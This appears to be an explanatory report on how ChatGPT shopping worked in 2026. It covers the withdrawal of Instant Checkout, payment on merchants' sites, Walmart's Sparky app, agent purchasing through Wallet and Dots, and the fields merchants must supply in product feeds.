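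The same study also suggests that tests run through OpenAI's programming interface for software developers may not reflect what people see on the ChatGPT website. The researchers sent identical questions to both within a fraction of a second. On average, the two sets of answers had only 12% of their source websites in common.

### Whether the relaunch improved accuracy

None of the tests above can confirm OpenAI's March claim of more relevant and up-to-date results, because none compared ChatGPT's answers to the same questions before and after 24 March 2026.

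Comparing separate tests does not solve the problem. In May 2025, Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode on 132 questions, asking each service every question three times from the San Francisco area. The two services agreed 47% of the time. The Dutch study used different questions, a different location and a different measure of agreement, so comparing its results with Amplifying's can't show whether there was progress. The September tests also came after OpenAI's June model update and July's apparent shift toward merchants' product feeds, either of which could have changed the results.

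Outsiders can no longer compare ChatGPT's answers from before and after the relaunch unless they saved suitable ones beforehand. OpenAI could have put its November questions to the March version and published the score beside the earlier 64% and 37%, but it has not done so.

The claim of fresher prices is plausible because direct feeds let merchants send updates faster. But OpenAI still warned of delays on its help page in December, and Product.ai's September results suggest that wrong prices remained common across AI assistants. The relaunch may have reduced errors, but the displayed prices may still be unreliable.

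### What to check before buying

OpenAI advises shoppers to confirm the final price, including taxes, fees and shipping, with the merchant. For the desk lamp, this means entering a delivery address at both shops and comparing the totals before paying. If a discount requires a membership or a minimum order, the checkout should show that too.

The next thing to check is whether the item is in stock in the right size or color. A listing may show a black lamp at $48 when only the white one is available at that price, or a merchant may have a jacket but not in the shopper's size. The model number is also worth checking, because the assistants often confused different versions.

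OpenAI also recommends reading the return and warranty policies, which can justify a higher price. If the totals were equal but Shop A charged $15 for returns and Shop B offered them free, Shop B would be the better choice for someone unsure whether the clamp fits the desk. Some manufacturers limit their warranty to products from authorized sellers, so an unusually cheap offer may come with less protection.

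Shoppers also have reason to check that a shop is real. In June 2026, Android Authority reported that The Guardian and the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found copies of real stores in ChatGPT's shopping results. Some imitated Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and bag retailer that had gone into administration in January and become part of Next. Customers who ordered from the fake shops lost money and exposed their payment details. OpenAI removed some of the sites after learning of them, according to Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results*.

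The problem persisted in November. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked the three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, among other questions, and examined 6,795 answers. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 8% of ChatGPT's answers, 15% of Perplexity's and 4% of Gemini's. When ChatGPT showed such a site, it gave a warning 24% of the time, more often than the other two.

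The 8% figure does not apply to ordinary product searches, because Podqi asked for shops and regional websites by brand. Someone searching for "a desk lamp under $60" may face a lower risk. The risk seems greatest for small brands, whose real websites shoppers are less likely to recognize. Finding an unfamiliar shop's web address through the brand's official account or packaging is safer than asking ChatGPT whether the site is genuine.

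Shoppers who find a mistake now have less guidance on reporting it. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI still invited users on its help page to report wrong prices and other incorrect product information. By 5 December it had removed that invitation, and its reporting instructions covered only products that violate its policies.

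## Paying on the merchant's own site

Since the March relaunch, shoppers who find a product in ChatGPT normally pay for it on the merchant's website. They get there by selecting a listing and choosing a merchant from the panel that opens. Most merchants never joined Instant Checkout, so shoppers already paid on those merchants' sites before March.

Suppose the shopper chooses the $54 desk lamp from Shop B. The link should lead to the right version, because OpenAI asks merchants in its documentation, *Agentic Commerce*, to supply a separate web address for each color or size that has its own page. The shopper adds the lamp to the cart and enters a delivery address, and the shop shows the final total. If it is higher than expected, the shopper can go back to the chat and try another merchant.

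### The Shopify version

On a phone, customers of Shopify merchants can pay without leaving the ChatGPT app. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, demonstrated this in a video on the day of the relaunch. According to Digital Commerce 360, when the shopper decides to buy, a browser window slides up over the chat and shows the merchant's mobile store. Shopify had told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) a week earlier that on the web version of ChatGPT, the store opens in a separate browser tab.

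The window in ChatGPT shows the merchant's own store, so merchants can keep the subscriptions, bundles and prices they offer elsewhere, and customers can use Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. Shopify's software processes the payment, calculates the tax and checks for fraud, according to eCommerce Fastlane's *Agentic Commerce on Shopify*. The order then appears in the merchant's Shopify account with orders from other channels.

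Shopify confusingly told merchants in an email of 11 March that buyers could "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reported that buyers would typically pay on the merchant's own store rather than through Instant Checkout. Shopify's wording is defensible on a phone, where the shopper never leaves the app. But the arrangement is a retreat from September 2025, when Shopify had promised sales in the chat with "no links or redirects".

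### Who is responsible for the order

As the seller, the merchant is responsible for refunds and complaints. If the lamp arrives with a cracked clamp, the shopper has to contact Shop B, and Shop B's return policy applies.

OpenAI probably can't help with a problem order. *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for sellers, warns that the company's support staff cannot manage merchants' policies or order reports. Shoppers should keep the merchant's confirmation email, since ChatGPT may have no record of the order. Someone who buys from three merchants will have three confirmations and three return policies to keep track of.

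Card details go to the merchant's checkout, and OpenAI has no part in the charge. OpenAI did not say in its March announcement whether the ChatGPT app records which store pages a shopper opens in its built-in browser.

### How Instant Checkout worked

Instant Checkout let shoppers make the same purchase inside the chat. The merchant was the legal seller then too, and its name appeared on the customer's card statement, but ChatGPT passed information between the shopper and the merchant.

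| Step | Instant Checkout | Merchant's own site |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the purchase | The shopper taps "Buy", and ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the merchant | The shopper opens the merchant's page and adds the product to the cart |
| Delivery address | ChatGPT passes it to the merchant | The shopper enters it on the site |
| Tax and shipping | The merchant calculates them, and ChatGPT displays them | The merchant calculates and displays them |
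| Payment details | ChatGPT passes a limited payment token to the merchant | The shopper pays through the merchant's checkout |
| Charge | The merchant accepts the order and charges the customer | The merchant accepts the order and charges the customer |
| After the sale | The merchant handles delivery and refunds, and sends order updates to ChatGPT | The merchant handles delivery and refunds, and deals directly with the customer |

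A checkout session is a temporary record of one purchase, which the merchant stores and ChatGPT can update. If Shop A, the merchant with the $48 lamp, had joined Instant Checkout, ChatGPT would have sent it the shopper's choice of item and delivery address. Shop A would have added shipping and tax and replied with the total of $64.79. If the shopper had picked faster delivery, ChatGPT would have sent that choice and received a new total. Shop A could also have replied that the lamp was out of stock.

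This helped shoppers because the merchant provided the total during the purchase. Someone with a $60 limit would have seen in the chat that Shop A's lamp was too expensive. With the handoff, they have to visit the shop to find that out.

The payment token replaced the card number. OpenAI set a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the merchant's payment provider issued a token with those limits. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), each token was valid only for a specific merchant and amount. Shop A could have charged up to $64.79 with its token, but no other shop could have used it. Stripe was the first payment provider to support the system.

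### Why OpenAI withdrew it

*OpenAI Scales Back Shopping Plans for ChatGPT*, by Gehan and Muppidi in The Information, broke the news weeks before OpenAI published its own reason on 24 March. OpenAI wrote that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide".

OpenAI did not explain what kind of flexibility was missing, but in October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer had told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout needed live stock levels, coupons, store pickup and a connection to the retailer's loyalty program, among other things. According to Modern Retail, it never reached that point. Each checkout session also allowed only one delivery address and one shipping option, according to OpenAI's documentation.

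The limit of one item per purchase was probably more annoying. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout with that limit and promised carts for several items next. Daniel Danker, who leads Walmart's work on AI, told Wired that customers feared getting "five boxes" when they wanted everything in one, according to Modern Retail. Many also had other items waiting in their Walmart carts. Walmart found that products sold inside ChatGPT had a lower conversion rate than those that required a click to its site. The limit seems to have come from ChatGPT's checkout rather than from ACP, whose specification allows several items in a session.

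Few Shopify merchants used the feature, though the two published counts conflict. Finkelstein told an investor conference on 3 March that around a dozen merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. That count included Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT. But about a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that the number selling through ChatGPT was closer to 30 and rising.

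Finkelstein's count was later and covered more assistants, so it should have been higher. He may have counted only merchants that were making sales, while the figure of 30 included all merchants with the feature switched on, but this is a guess. The discrepancy matters little, because even 30 merchants would be about one in 33,000 of the million that OpenAI had said were coming.

Finkelstein said the AI companies were responsible for the delay, according to The Decoder. The Information's reporting, which The Decoder summarized, supports him. OpenAI had to connect each retailer individually, and by February it had not built systems to collect state sales taxes and pay them to the states. OpenAI did not mention either problem in its March announcement.

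The tax problem is puzzling because OpenAI's documentation says the merchant calculates and collects sales tax. Many US states require online marketplaces to collect tax on sales by the businesses they host, so OpenAI may have needed its own system in case those laws applied to ChatGPT.

The Information also reported that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. This claim came from one unnamed person familiar with the project, so the many articles that repeated it add no new evidence. But an Etsy spokesperson also told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout had not brought in a large volume of sales, although the company found ChatGPT valuable for sending visitors to its site. In a March 2026 Forrester survey, people in the US, UK and Canada who regularly used AI tools to find answers said they used them least for completing purchases.

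Etsy had millions of items available through Instant Checkout, so a shortage of products can't explain its low sales there. The one-item limit also probably mattered less on Etsy than at Walmart, since people often buy a vase or a keychain on its own. The most likely main cause is shoppers' reluctance to pay in a chat or their unfamiliarity with the option. The tax and connection problems better explain why OpenAI did not quickly add more merchants.

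### What each side gained and lost

Merchants regained control of the sale. On its own site, Shop B can suggest a bulb to go with the lamp, offer a coupon, or invite the customer to join a loyalty program. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that retailers want to show customers their other products, and that they risk becoming interchangeable suppliers if someone else controls the customer relationship.

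Merchants also get more customer data. Under Instant Checkout, OpenAI shared only what the merchant needed to complete the order. On its own site, a merchant can see much more, such as which other products the visitor looked at. It can also add a tag to the links in its product feed to identify visitors who came from ChatGPT listings.

Shopify merchants had faced a 4% OpenAI fee on Instant Checkout sales, on top of Shopify's usual payment charges, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026). On a $54 lamp, the fee would have been $2.16, or about $3.78 with the payment charges. Google and Microsoft charged no extra fee for purchases through their assistants at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

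In return, merchants accept that some shoppers will give up before paying. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card they had on file. A first-time customer of Shop B may have to type in a name, an address and a card number, which is tedious on a phone. Shop Pay and other services that save these details reduce the problem.

Some retailers still wanted to try selling in a chat. On the day of the relaunch, Gap announced that shoppers would be able to buy its clothes within Gemini, as reported in Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

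Shoppers can now buy several items from a merchant in one order and use its discounts, but they have to judge whether the site is safe. Merchants had to apply to OpenAI and pass technical tests to offer Instant Checkout, which probably made it harder for a fake shop to join. The copies of real stores found in ChatGPT's results in June 2026 show the risk of paying on an unfamiliar site.

OpenAI gave up its commission, though it can't have earned much from so few sales. It also lost information about purchases. Instant Checkout merchants reported orders and refunds to ChatGPT, but now that OpenAI sends shoppers to the merchant's own site, it may never learn whether they bought the product. That makes it harder to tell a good recommendation from one that only attracted a click. However, OpenAI no longer has to connect to every merchant's checkout, and it can still earn money from advertising.

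### Whether shoppers can still pay inside ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, which covers purchases completed "inside ChatGPT", was still online in August 2026. But a specification is weak evidence that any merchant is using the feature, and nearly all the other evidence suggests that the feature has ended.

CNBC reported on 20 March that OpenAI had confirmed the end of Instant Checkout, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*. In September, OpenAI's help page for Shopify sellers described only checkout on the merchant's own store. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) treated the feature as finished in November.

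OpenAI has also changed its account of how it ranks merchants that sell the same product. In September 2025 it listed support for Instant Checkout as a factor. By December 2026 it had dropped this factor from the list on its shopping help page, which also has no instructions for paying in the chat.

Ordinary shoppers therefore almost certainly can't pay from a product listing in December 2026. OpenAI could still be running a private trial with an approved merchant, but there is no sign of one. OpenAI may have kept the specification for retailer apps. It planned to keep working with Stripe on ACP for purchases in those apps, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*.

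On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a different way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) pay for purchases (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It was first available to Pro subscribers in the United States, for use with dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Users must be at least 18 and have an eligible US card.

The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves the payment with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that users still buy directly from the merchant, which controls prices, delivery and returns.

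With Wallet, as with Instant Checkout, the shopper approves a payment in ChatGPT and the merchant receives a token. But OpenAI designed Wallet to work with merchants' existing payment systems, so it should not require connecting each merchant's checkout to ChatGPT. OpenAI is also taking no commission for now (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

Merchants can still prevent these purchases, sometimes by accident. A website's security software may block an agent, or a fraud system may reject a legitimate order. OpenAI has published guidance for merchants on avoiding both problems. Some companies block agents deliberately. Amazon does not let agents buy on its site, and United Airlines announced two days before Wallet's launch that it would stop them from booking tickets.

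## Buying through Walmart's app and other retailer services in ChatGPT

Most merchants send ChatGPT's shoppers to their own websites, but Walmart has put a version of its store inside ChatGPT. This app opened on the day of the relaunch and runs on Sparky, the shopping assistant that Walmart already offered on its website and in its phone app.

### A purchase from start to finish

Daniel Danker of Walmart explained the design to investors three weeks before the launch, according to the transcript *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (Walmart, 2026). If a shopper asks ChatGPT for a clamp-on desk lamp under $60 and taps a Walmart listing, Sparky opens within ChatGPT and handles the rest of the purchase.

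Shoppers link their Walmart account to the app by signing in. Walmart can then apply paying members' prices and fees, and use the shopper's earlier purchases, including those in its stores, to decide what to show.

Next, the shopper can search by talking to Sparky. Danker gave an example from Walmart's own app, in which a customer needs tires but doesn't know the size. Sparky asks what car they drive, whether they need one tire or four, and whether they can wait until tomorrow. If they can't wait, it shows only the tires in stock at the local store. For the lamp, Sparky might suggest a bulb, since many lamps come without one.

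The lamp then goes into the same cart the shopper uses on Walmart's website and phone app. If they added milk and laundry detergent on their phone earlier in the week, they can buy everything in one order. They can also leave the lamp in the cart and pay the next day in Walmart's app.

The shared cart is the least certain of these steps. OpenAI confirmed account linking, loyalty benefits and Walmart payments in its launch announcement but did not mention the cart. However, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) also described synchronized carts on the day of the launch, so the feature probably arrived as planned.

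Shoppers who want to compare merchants should do so before they open Walmart's app in ChatGPT, because Walmart chooses the products shown there and a cheaper lamp at another shop will not appear. Danker also told investors that Walmart selects and ranks products in ChatGPT as it does in its own app, and that it considers advertisers' needs when doing so. A product may therefore be suggested partly because its maker paid Walmart.

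Sparky may also be worse at answering questions than ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, Danker acknowledged shortly before the launch that Sparky was slow and gave weak answers often enough for some customers to dismiss it. Walmart says customers who use Sparky spend about 35% more per order than others, but that may be because people with long shopping lists are more likely to use it.

### Where the payment takes place

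Shoppers pay through Walmart's payment systems, according to both OpenAI and EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky*. The reports differ on whether the shopper places the order inside ChatGPT or on Walmart's website.

OpenAI listed payments among the functions of the Walmart "environment" in ChatGPT, which suggests that customers can check out there. Retail Dive likewise wrote that the app supports the whole shopping process. But Axios grouped Walmart with retailers that let people browse in a chat and then buy on the retailer's own site. In April, Forrester said it was unclear whether Sparky would handle payments directly, and that most merchants with ChatGPT apps seemed to send customers to their websites to pay.

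Walmart's checkout most likely appears inside ChatGPT, as OpenAI describes it. OpenAI built the app with Walmart, so its description is the most direct evidence. Where checkout appears makes little practical difference to the shopper, since Walmart is the seller either way.

Neither company seems to have announced the release of the iPhone and Android versions that were due to follow the web version, so it is unclear whether or when they came out. Phone users without the app can still follow a link from a listing to Walmart's site.

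### The trial that came before the app

Walmart had first tried selling through Instant Checkout. It announced the plan on 14 October 2025 (Walmart, 2025). Chain Store Age's *Walmart introduces tailored ChatGPT environment* reports that the agreement also covered Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouses. Sales began in November with about 200,000 products, according to Goodwin's *Walmart*.

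That is slightly more than the 150,000 to 180,000 items in a large Walmart store, but only about 0.04% of the nearly 500 million products on Walmart's online marketplace. In January 2026, David Guggina, head of Walmart's US business, told Fortune (2026) that selling through ChatGPT was in its "very early days".

The two best-selling items were vitamin and protein supplements. Danker suspected that many of these sales began with a health question, such as what to know when starting a GLP-1 weight-loss drug, and that ChatGPT brought up protein during the conversation. By contrast, people mostly use Walmart's own search box to look for bananas, bread, milk and eggs. PPC Land reported that more than half of the Instant Checkout orders were for car products, beauty, home management, hardware and tools.

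Danker said in March 2026 that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was one third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for products that required a click to Walmart's site. He called the in-chat experience "unsatisfying".

Danker blamed the limit of one item per order. Walmart's customers often fill a cart over several days. In his example, they add peanut butter one day, aluminum foil the next and a birthday gift on the evening they pay. Instant Checkout could not add to that cart. It also could not remind someone buying a television to get an HDMI cable, so the customer might not realize they needed one until they set up the television.

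The best-sellers fit this explanation, since they tended to cost enough to avoid the extra charges that Walmart adds to small orders. It makes sense to order a $40 tub of protein powder on its own, but not a $3 roll of foil.

Still, the conversion figures do not show how much of the gap the checkout caused, because the two groups contained different products. The table uses invented numbers in which the checkout makes no difference. In it, shoppers buy everyday items 4.5% of the time and expensive items 0.5% of the time, wherever they pay.

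| | Shoppers, paying in ChatGPT | Purchases | Shoppers, clicking to Walmart | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday items | 1,000 | 45 | 5,000 | 225 |
| Expensive items | 7,000 | 35 | 3,000 | 15 |
| Total | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 8,000 | 240 (3%) |

The threefold gap comes entirely from the larger share of expensive items in the ChatGPT group. The real mix could also have narrowed the gap. If Walmart chose 200,000 products that were especially easy to sell, the checkout was even worse than the ratio suggests.

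Walmart also has not explained whom it counted as a shopper. If it counted everyone who saw a product in the in-chat group but only those who clicked a link in the other, in-chat checkout could have sold more despite its lower rate. For example, if 8,000 people saw a lamp, 1,000 clicked through and 30 of those bought it, the rate would be 3%. If 1% of the 8,000 viewers bought the lamp through in-chat checkout instead, the rate would be a third as high, but Walmart would sell 80 lamps.

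A better test would have offered the same products to similar shoppers and assigned each shopper a checkout at random, but Walmart has not published one. Its decision to leave Instant Checkout is better evidence than the ratio, because the company could see its full sales data and had little reason to give up a system that worked.

However, Walmart had a good reason to stay in ChatGPT. Danker said that ChatGPT brought in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because heavy ChatGPT users differ from Walmart's typical customers.

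The only published figure for Sparky's performance in ChatGPT comes from a pilot, in which users had a conversion rate about 70% as high as people who shopped directly on Walmart.com. Forrester reported the figure, which it took from another publication's report of what Walmart had said. The earlier comparison was with people who clicked through from ChatGPT, not direct visitors to Walmart.com, so even if the 70% figure is accurate, it does not mean that Sparky doubled the earlier rate. Neither Walmart nor OpenAI seems to have published sales results for the app since March.

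### How other retailers' services compare

Other retailers have offered less complete services than Walmart or have published fewer details. For comparison, the table includes Etsy's use of Instant Checkout, which was not a retailer app.

| Retailer | Account linking | Loyalty benefits | Cart | Place of payment | Launch and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Yes | Yes | Shared with Walmart's site and phone app | Walmart's checkout, probably inside ChatGPT | Web on 24 March 2026; phone dates not announced |
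| Sephora | Probably, to apply loyalty benefits | Yes | Not described | Probably Sephora's site; payment in the app planned | Announced as launching in March 2026 |
| Target | Unclear | Unclear | Several items in one order | Unclear | Announced in November 2025; current status unclear |
| Instacart | Yes | Not described | The app fills it from local shops | Instacart's app inside ChatGPT | Announced in December 2025; current status unclear |
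| Etsy | Not described | None announced | One item at a time | Inside ChatGPT until March 2026, then Etsy's site | Instant Checkout ended; no app confirmed |

Sephora's app is the closest to Walmart's in purpose. Axios reported that the app would combine the beauty chain's loyalty program with personal recommendations and add in-app payment later. Until then, a regular customer might get suggestions based on past purchases but still have to buy on Sephora's site.

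Instacart, which delivers groceries from local stores, designed its app to fill a whole cart at once. Users can ask ChatGPT to help them shop on Instacart for apple pie ingredients, for example, and ChatGPT can suggest the app when they mention recipes or meals. After they sign in, the app finds the ingredients at local retailers and prepares a cart for them to review. OpenAI said they could then pay in the Instacart app without switching tabs.

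Months before Walmart's launch, Instacart's design showed that a ChatGPT app could include payment. This makes it more plausible that Walmart's checkout also opens in the chat. It also conflicts with Forrester's timeline, which says that ChatGPT apps did not support direct payment in early March. Elsewhere, the same article says that they technically did. It is unclear whether Instacart kept this form of payment after OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout.

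Running an app is separate from supplying product data for ordinary listings, which Target and Sephora also do. So a shopper may see a Target lamp in ChatGPT and buy it on Target's website without opening a Target app.

### Asking a merchant's Business Agent

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI introduced a simpler way for merchants to deal with shoppers in ChatGPT. *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* describes Business Hub, where a company can claim its profile, update its information and see how people engage with it. Eligible companies can also create a Business Agent to answer shoppers' questions.

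The agent uses the merchant's product and policy information and follows guidelines that the merchant controls, according to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*. Someone considering the desk lamp could ask whether the clamp fits a two-inch desktop or who pays for returns. The agent can give a useful answer only if the merchant has supplied those details. For an expensive purchase, reading the return policy itself is still safer.

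Business Hub is available wherever ChatGPT operates, but Business Agents are limited to eligible online shops and online service companies in the United States. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* that both were free at launch. Six days after the announcement, Schwartz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* that some people had started to see Business Agents but that he did not yet have access. His example showed an agent for Chewy, an American pet supplies retailer.

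In the March design, a merchant that wanted its own assistant in ChatGPT had to build an app, as Walmart did with Sparky. With a Business Agent, a merchant can use its existing product information and OpenAI's tools instead, which should suit small shops that can't afford an app. OpenAI says the agents can answer questions and help customers "take the next step", but it has not announced a shared cart or a checkout within them, so shoppers will probably still pay on the merchant's site.

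### Letting a personal agent buy

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can do more of the shopping themselves. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

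In the March design, a shopper looking for a lamp compares the listings, chooses one and fills in the merchant's checkout form. With Dots, the shopper could ask for a clamp lamp under $60 including delivery and leave the search and the order form to the agent.

Whether the user has to approve a payment depends on how the agent pays. ChatGPT Wallet requires approval for every payment. OpenAI says users also keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes when they pay with Wallet. But Wallet started with Pro subscribers in the United States, so people who gained access to Dots in December may have to rely on payment details saved in their connected accounts.

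Approval matters because the shopper may not have seen the alternatives or the product page. An agent could order the wrong version of a product as easily as a chatbot could recommend it, and the approval screen may be the shopper's last chance to catch the mistake.

Walmart is preparing its own controls for such agents. On 21 October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, a gateway for agents and new terms of use. Customers will be able to register each AI assistant separately in their Walmart account, see its purchases apart from their own and delete its profile at any time. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart compared this to adding an authorized user to a credit card.

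The customer can approve every order or set a spending limit of $50, $100 or $200. The agent never sees the card details, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). It is unclear whether the limit applies to each order or to a longer period. If a $100 limit applies to each order, an agent could place four $90 orders in a month and spend $360.

Walmart planned to launch Agent Profiles by late November, but it is unclear whether it did or whether Dots can use them. The Straits Times cited Meta's agent, Muse, as an example of an assistant that could shop this way, and Walmart presented the tools as open to AI agents in general.

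These profiles allow purchases without the customer present, which Walmart's March app does not. A spending limit of $50 or $100 suits groceries better than furniture. Danker had told investors in March that he expected people to hand over routine orders, such as the same butter every week, but to keep choosing clothes and furniture themselves.

Other retailers are setting their own rules for shopping agents. Angie Brown, The Home Depot's chief information officer, told PYMNTS that the company plans to admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they are shopping for. Amazon blocked Muse in September and has moved to restrict agents from OpenAI and Google. An agent asked to find the cheapest lamp may therefore compare only the shops that admit it, so a separate check of Amazon could turn up a lower price.

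## How merchants supply product data

A product can get into ChatGPT's results in four ways. ChatGPT can find it on a public web page, an outside company can supply its details, Shopify can include it in Shopify Catalog, or the merchant can send OpenAI a product feed directly. Only a direct feed requires OpenAI's approval.

| Route | What the merchant does | Who has to accept the merchant |
|---|---|---|
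| Public web pages | Publishes a product page | Nobody |
| Outside data providers | Often nothing | The provider, if it sets conditions |
| Shopify Catalog | Keeps its product details in Shopify up to date | Shopify, under its own eligibility rules |
| Direct feed through ACP | Sends OpenAI a file, itself or through another company | OpenAI |

ChatGPT can show a product without any effort by the merchant, using data from web pages and third-party providers. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists third-party providers as a source of product data, and on 4 December 2026 OpenAI's *Submit product feeds* listed retail and public web sources alongside feeds.

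A merchant that relies on these sources has little control over its listings. If Shop B cuts the lamp's price from $54 to $49, it can update its own page but must then wait for the new price to reach ChatGPT. Sending a feed only partly solves this, because ChatGPT can still use the other sources. OpenAI has not explained which price ChatGPT shows when its sources list different prices.

Shopify merchants correct a price or description in Shopify's software. OpenAI refers them to Shopify's help pages for the eligibility rules. OpenAI promised in March that they had no extra work to do, but that promise applies to the connection with ChatGPT. If a merchant enters the wrong size in Shopify, ChatGPT will presumably show the wrong size too.

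### The extension of ACP in March

Target, Wayfair and five other large retailers had already connected when OpenAI extended ACP to product discovery. OpenAI also said that merchants could send their data through companies they already used, such as Salesforce and Stripe.

With Stripe, the merchant uploads its catalog as a table and can try it in a test environment first. Stripe then checks the data and converts it to the format each AI assistant needs, according to Stripe's *Catalog feed*. A merchant that sells through several assistants therefore needs only one feed.

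Feeds first appear in the release list of *Agentic Commerce Protocol* (ACP), the public standard's code repository, in the version of 17 April 2026, more than three weeks after the relaunch. The seven retailers probably connected using OpenAI's own feed specification, which was older. WordLift's *The Product Ontology for the Agentic Commerce* described a new version of that specification on 5 March. ACP was still marked as a beta in September, according to Fynd (2026).

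No complete public list of participating merchants exists, and merchants are unlikely to publish one because OpenAI's feed terms of 3 June prohibit them from making public statements about the relationship unless the law requires it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI named the seven merchants itself, before it published those terms.

### Getting approval

For most of 2026, a merchant that wanted to send a direct feed had to fill in an online form and wait for approval. In July OpenAI was reviewing applications on a rolling basis, according to commercetools, which makes software for online stores. Customers of commercetools needed approval even though the company produced the feed for them. They also had to be US merchants with a US bank account. The bank account requirement may have been left over from Instant Checkout, since a business doesn't need an account to send a list of products.

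On 11 November, the day after the launch of Business Hub, OpenAI's *Get Started* still limited feeds to approved partners. By 4 December OpenAI had changed the procedure. A merchant now claims its business in Business Hub, verifies its identity, and gets access to the product upload. Claiming a business can still involve an application, but OpenAI no longer describes feeds as limited to selected partners.

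The identity check should make it harder for a fake shop to enter ChatGPT through a feed, but it doesn't affect fake shops that ChatGPT finds on the web.

### Preparing and sending the catalog

Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, an approved merchant first chose whether to upload its product data as a file or send it through an API, which connects the merchant's software directly to OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Get Started* recommended uploading a file of the entire catalog once a day and sending updates through the API in between. A merchant with a small catalog could use the API for everything.

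The merchant then prepares one row for each version of a product that a customer can buy. A T-shirt in four colors and six sizes takes 24 rows, each with its own price and stock status.

OpenAI recommends starting with a sample of around 100 products, with every required field filled in, so that the merchant can fix errors before sending the rest. The usual errors are missing fields, outdated field names and badly formatted values. The merchant then checks its first full file and automates the process, according to OpenAI's *Overview* of file uploads from October 2026. Merchants can split very large catalogs into files of up to 500,000 products.

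Each new file has the same name as the last one and replaces it. OpenAI recommends sending the full catalog at least once a day, but a daily file can leave prices out of date for hours. Suppose Shop B sends its file at 2 a.m. and cuts the lamp's price at 9 a.m. If the shop relies on the feed alone, ChatGPT could show the old price for 17 hours, plus the time OpenAI takes to process the new file.

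API updates were supposed to close this gap, but few merchants may have been able to use them. In July Productsup, a company that manages product feeds for merchants, reported that OpenAI had suspended main-feed submissions through the API until at least late 2026 (*OpenAI Product Feed*). A merchant with approval and file-upload credentials asked on OpenAI's developer forum how to get API access, because the documentation did not explain it (*How can merchants enable product feed API access?*). OpenAI's August guide still recommended the API, but the November version dropped it for product data, which suggests that Productsup was right about the API's availability in practice.

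As of 4 December, merchants can upload a file by hand, place it at a web address, or send it by SFTP, a standard way to transfer files securely. All three methods deliver the full catalog, so Shop B would have to send everything again to correct one price.

Promotions are the exception. OpenAI wrote in August that merchants could submit them only through the API, and it still directed them there in November. A promotion needs a title, a start and end time, and a benefit, which can be an amount off, a percentage off or free shipping. Merchants can limit a promotion to certain products or versions, according to OpenAI. Merchants without API access apparently had no way to submit promotions, even though OpenAI had presented them as part of the March update.

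Merchants that use both methods have to be careful with prices. In the file, "price" is the regular price, and $18 is written as "18.00 USD". In the API documentation from July, "price" is the current selling price, and the amount is in cents. Sending 18 instead of 1800 would list an $18 mug for 18 cents.

### The required fields

The current version of OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, dated 24 November 2026, requires nine basic fields and two country fields in every row of a merchant's feed. Its example product is a blue mug from an invented brand, Northline.

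| Field | Value for the mug | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `item_id` | MUG-350-BLUE | A permanent code for this exact version |
| `title` | Blue ceramic mug, 350 mL | The product's name |
| `description` | Dishwasher-safe glazed ceramic mug with a handle. | A factual description in plain text |
| `url` | The address of the mug's page | Where the shopper goes to buy it |
| `brand` | Northline | The brand on the product page |
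| `seller_name` | Northline Home | The merchant making the offer |
| `image_url` | The address of the mug's picture | The main image of this version |
| `price` | 18.00 USD | The regular price |
| `availability` | in_stock | The current stock status |
| `target_countries` | US | Where the merchant wants to sell |
| `store_country` | US | Where the store is based |

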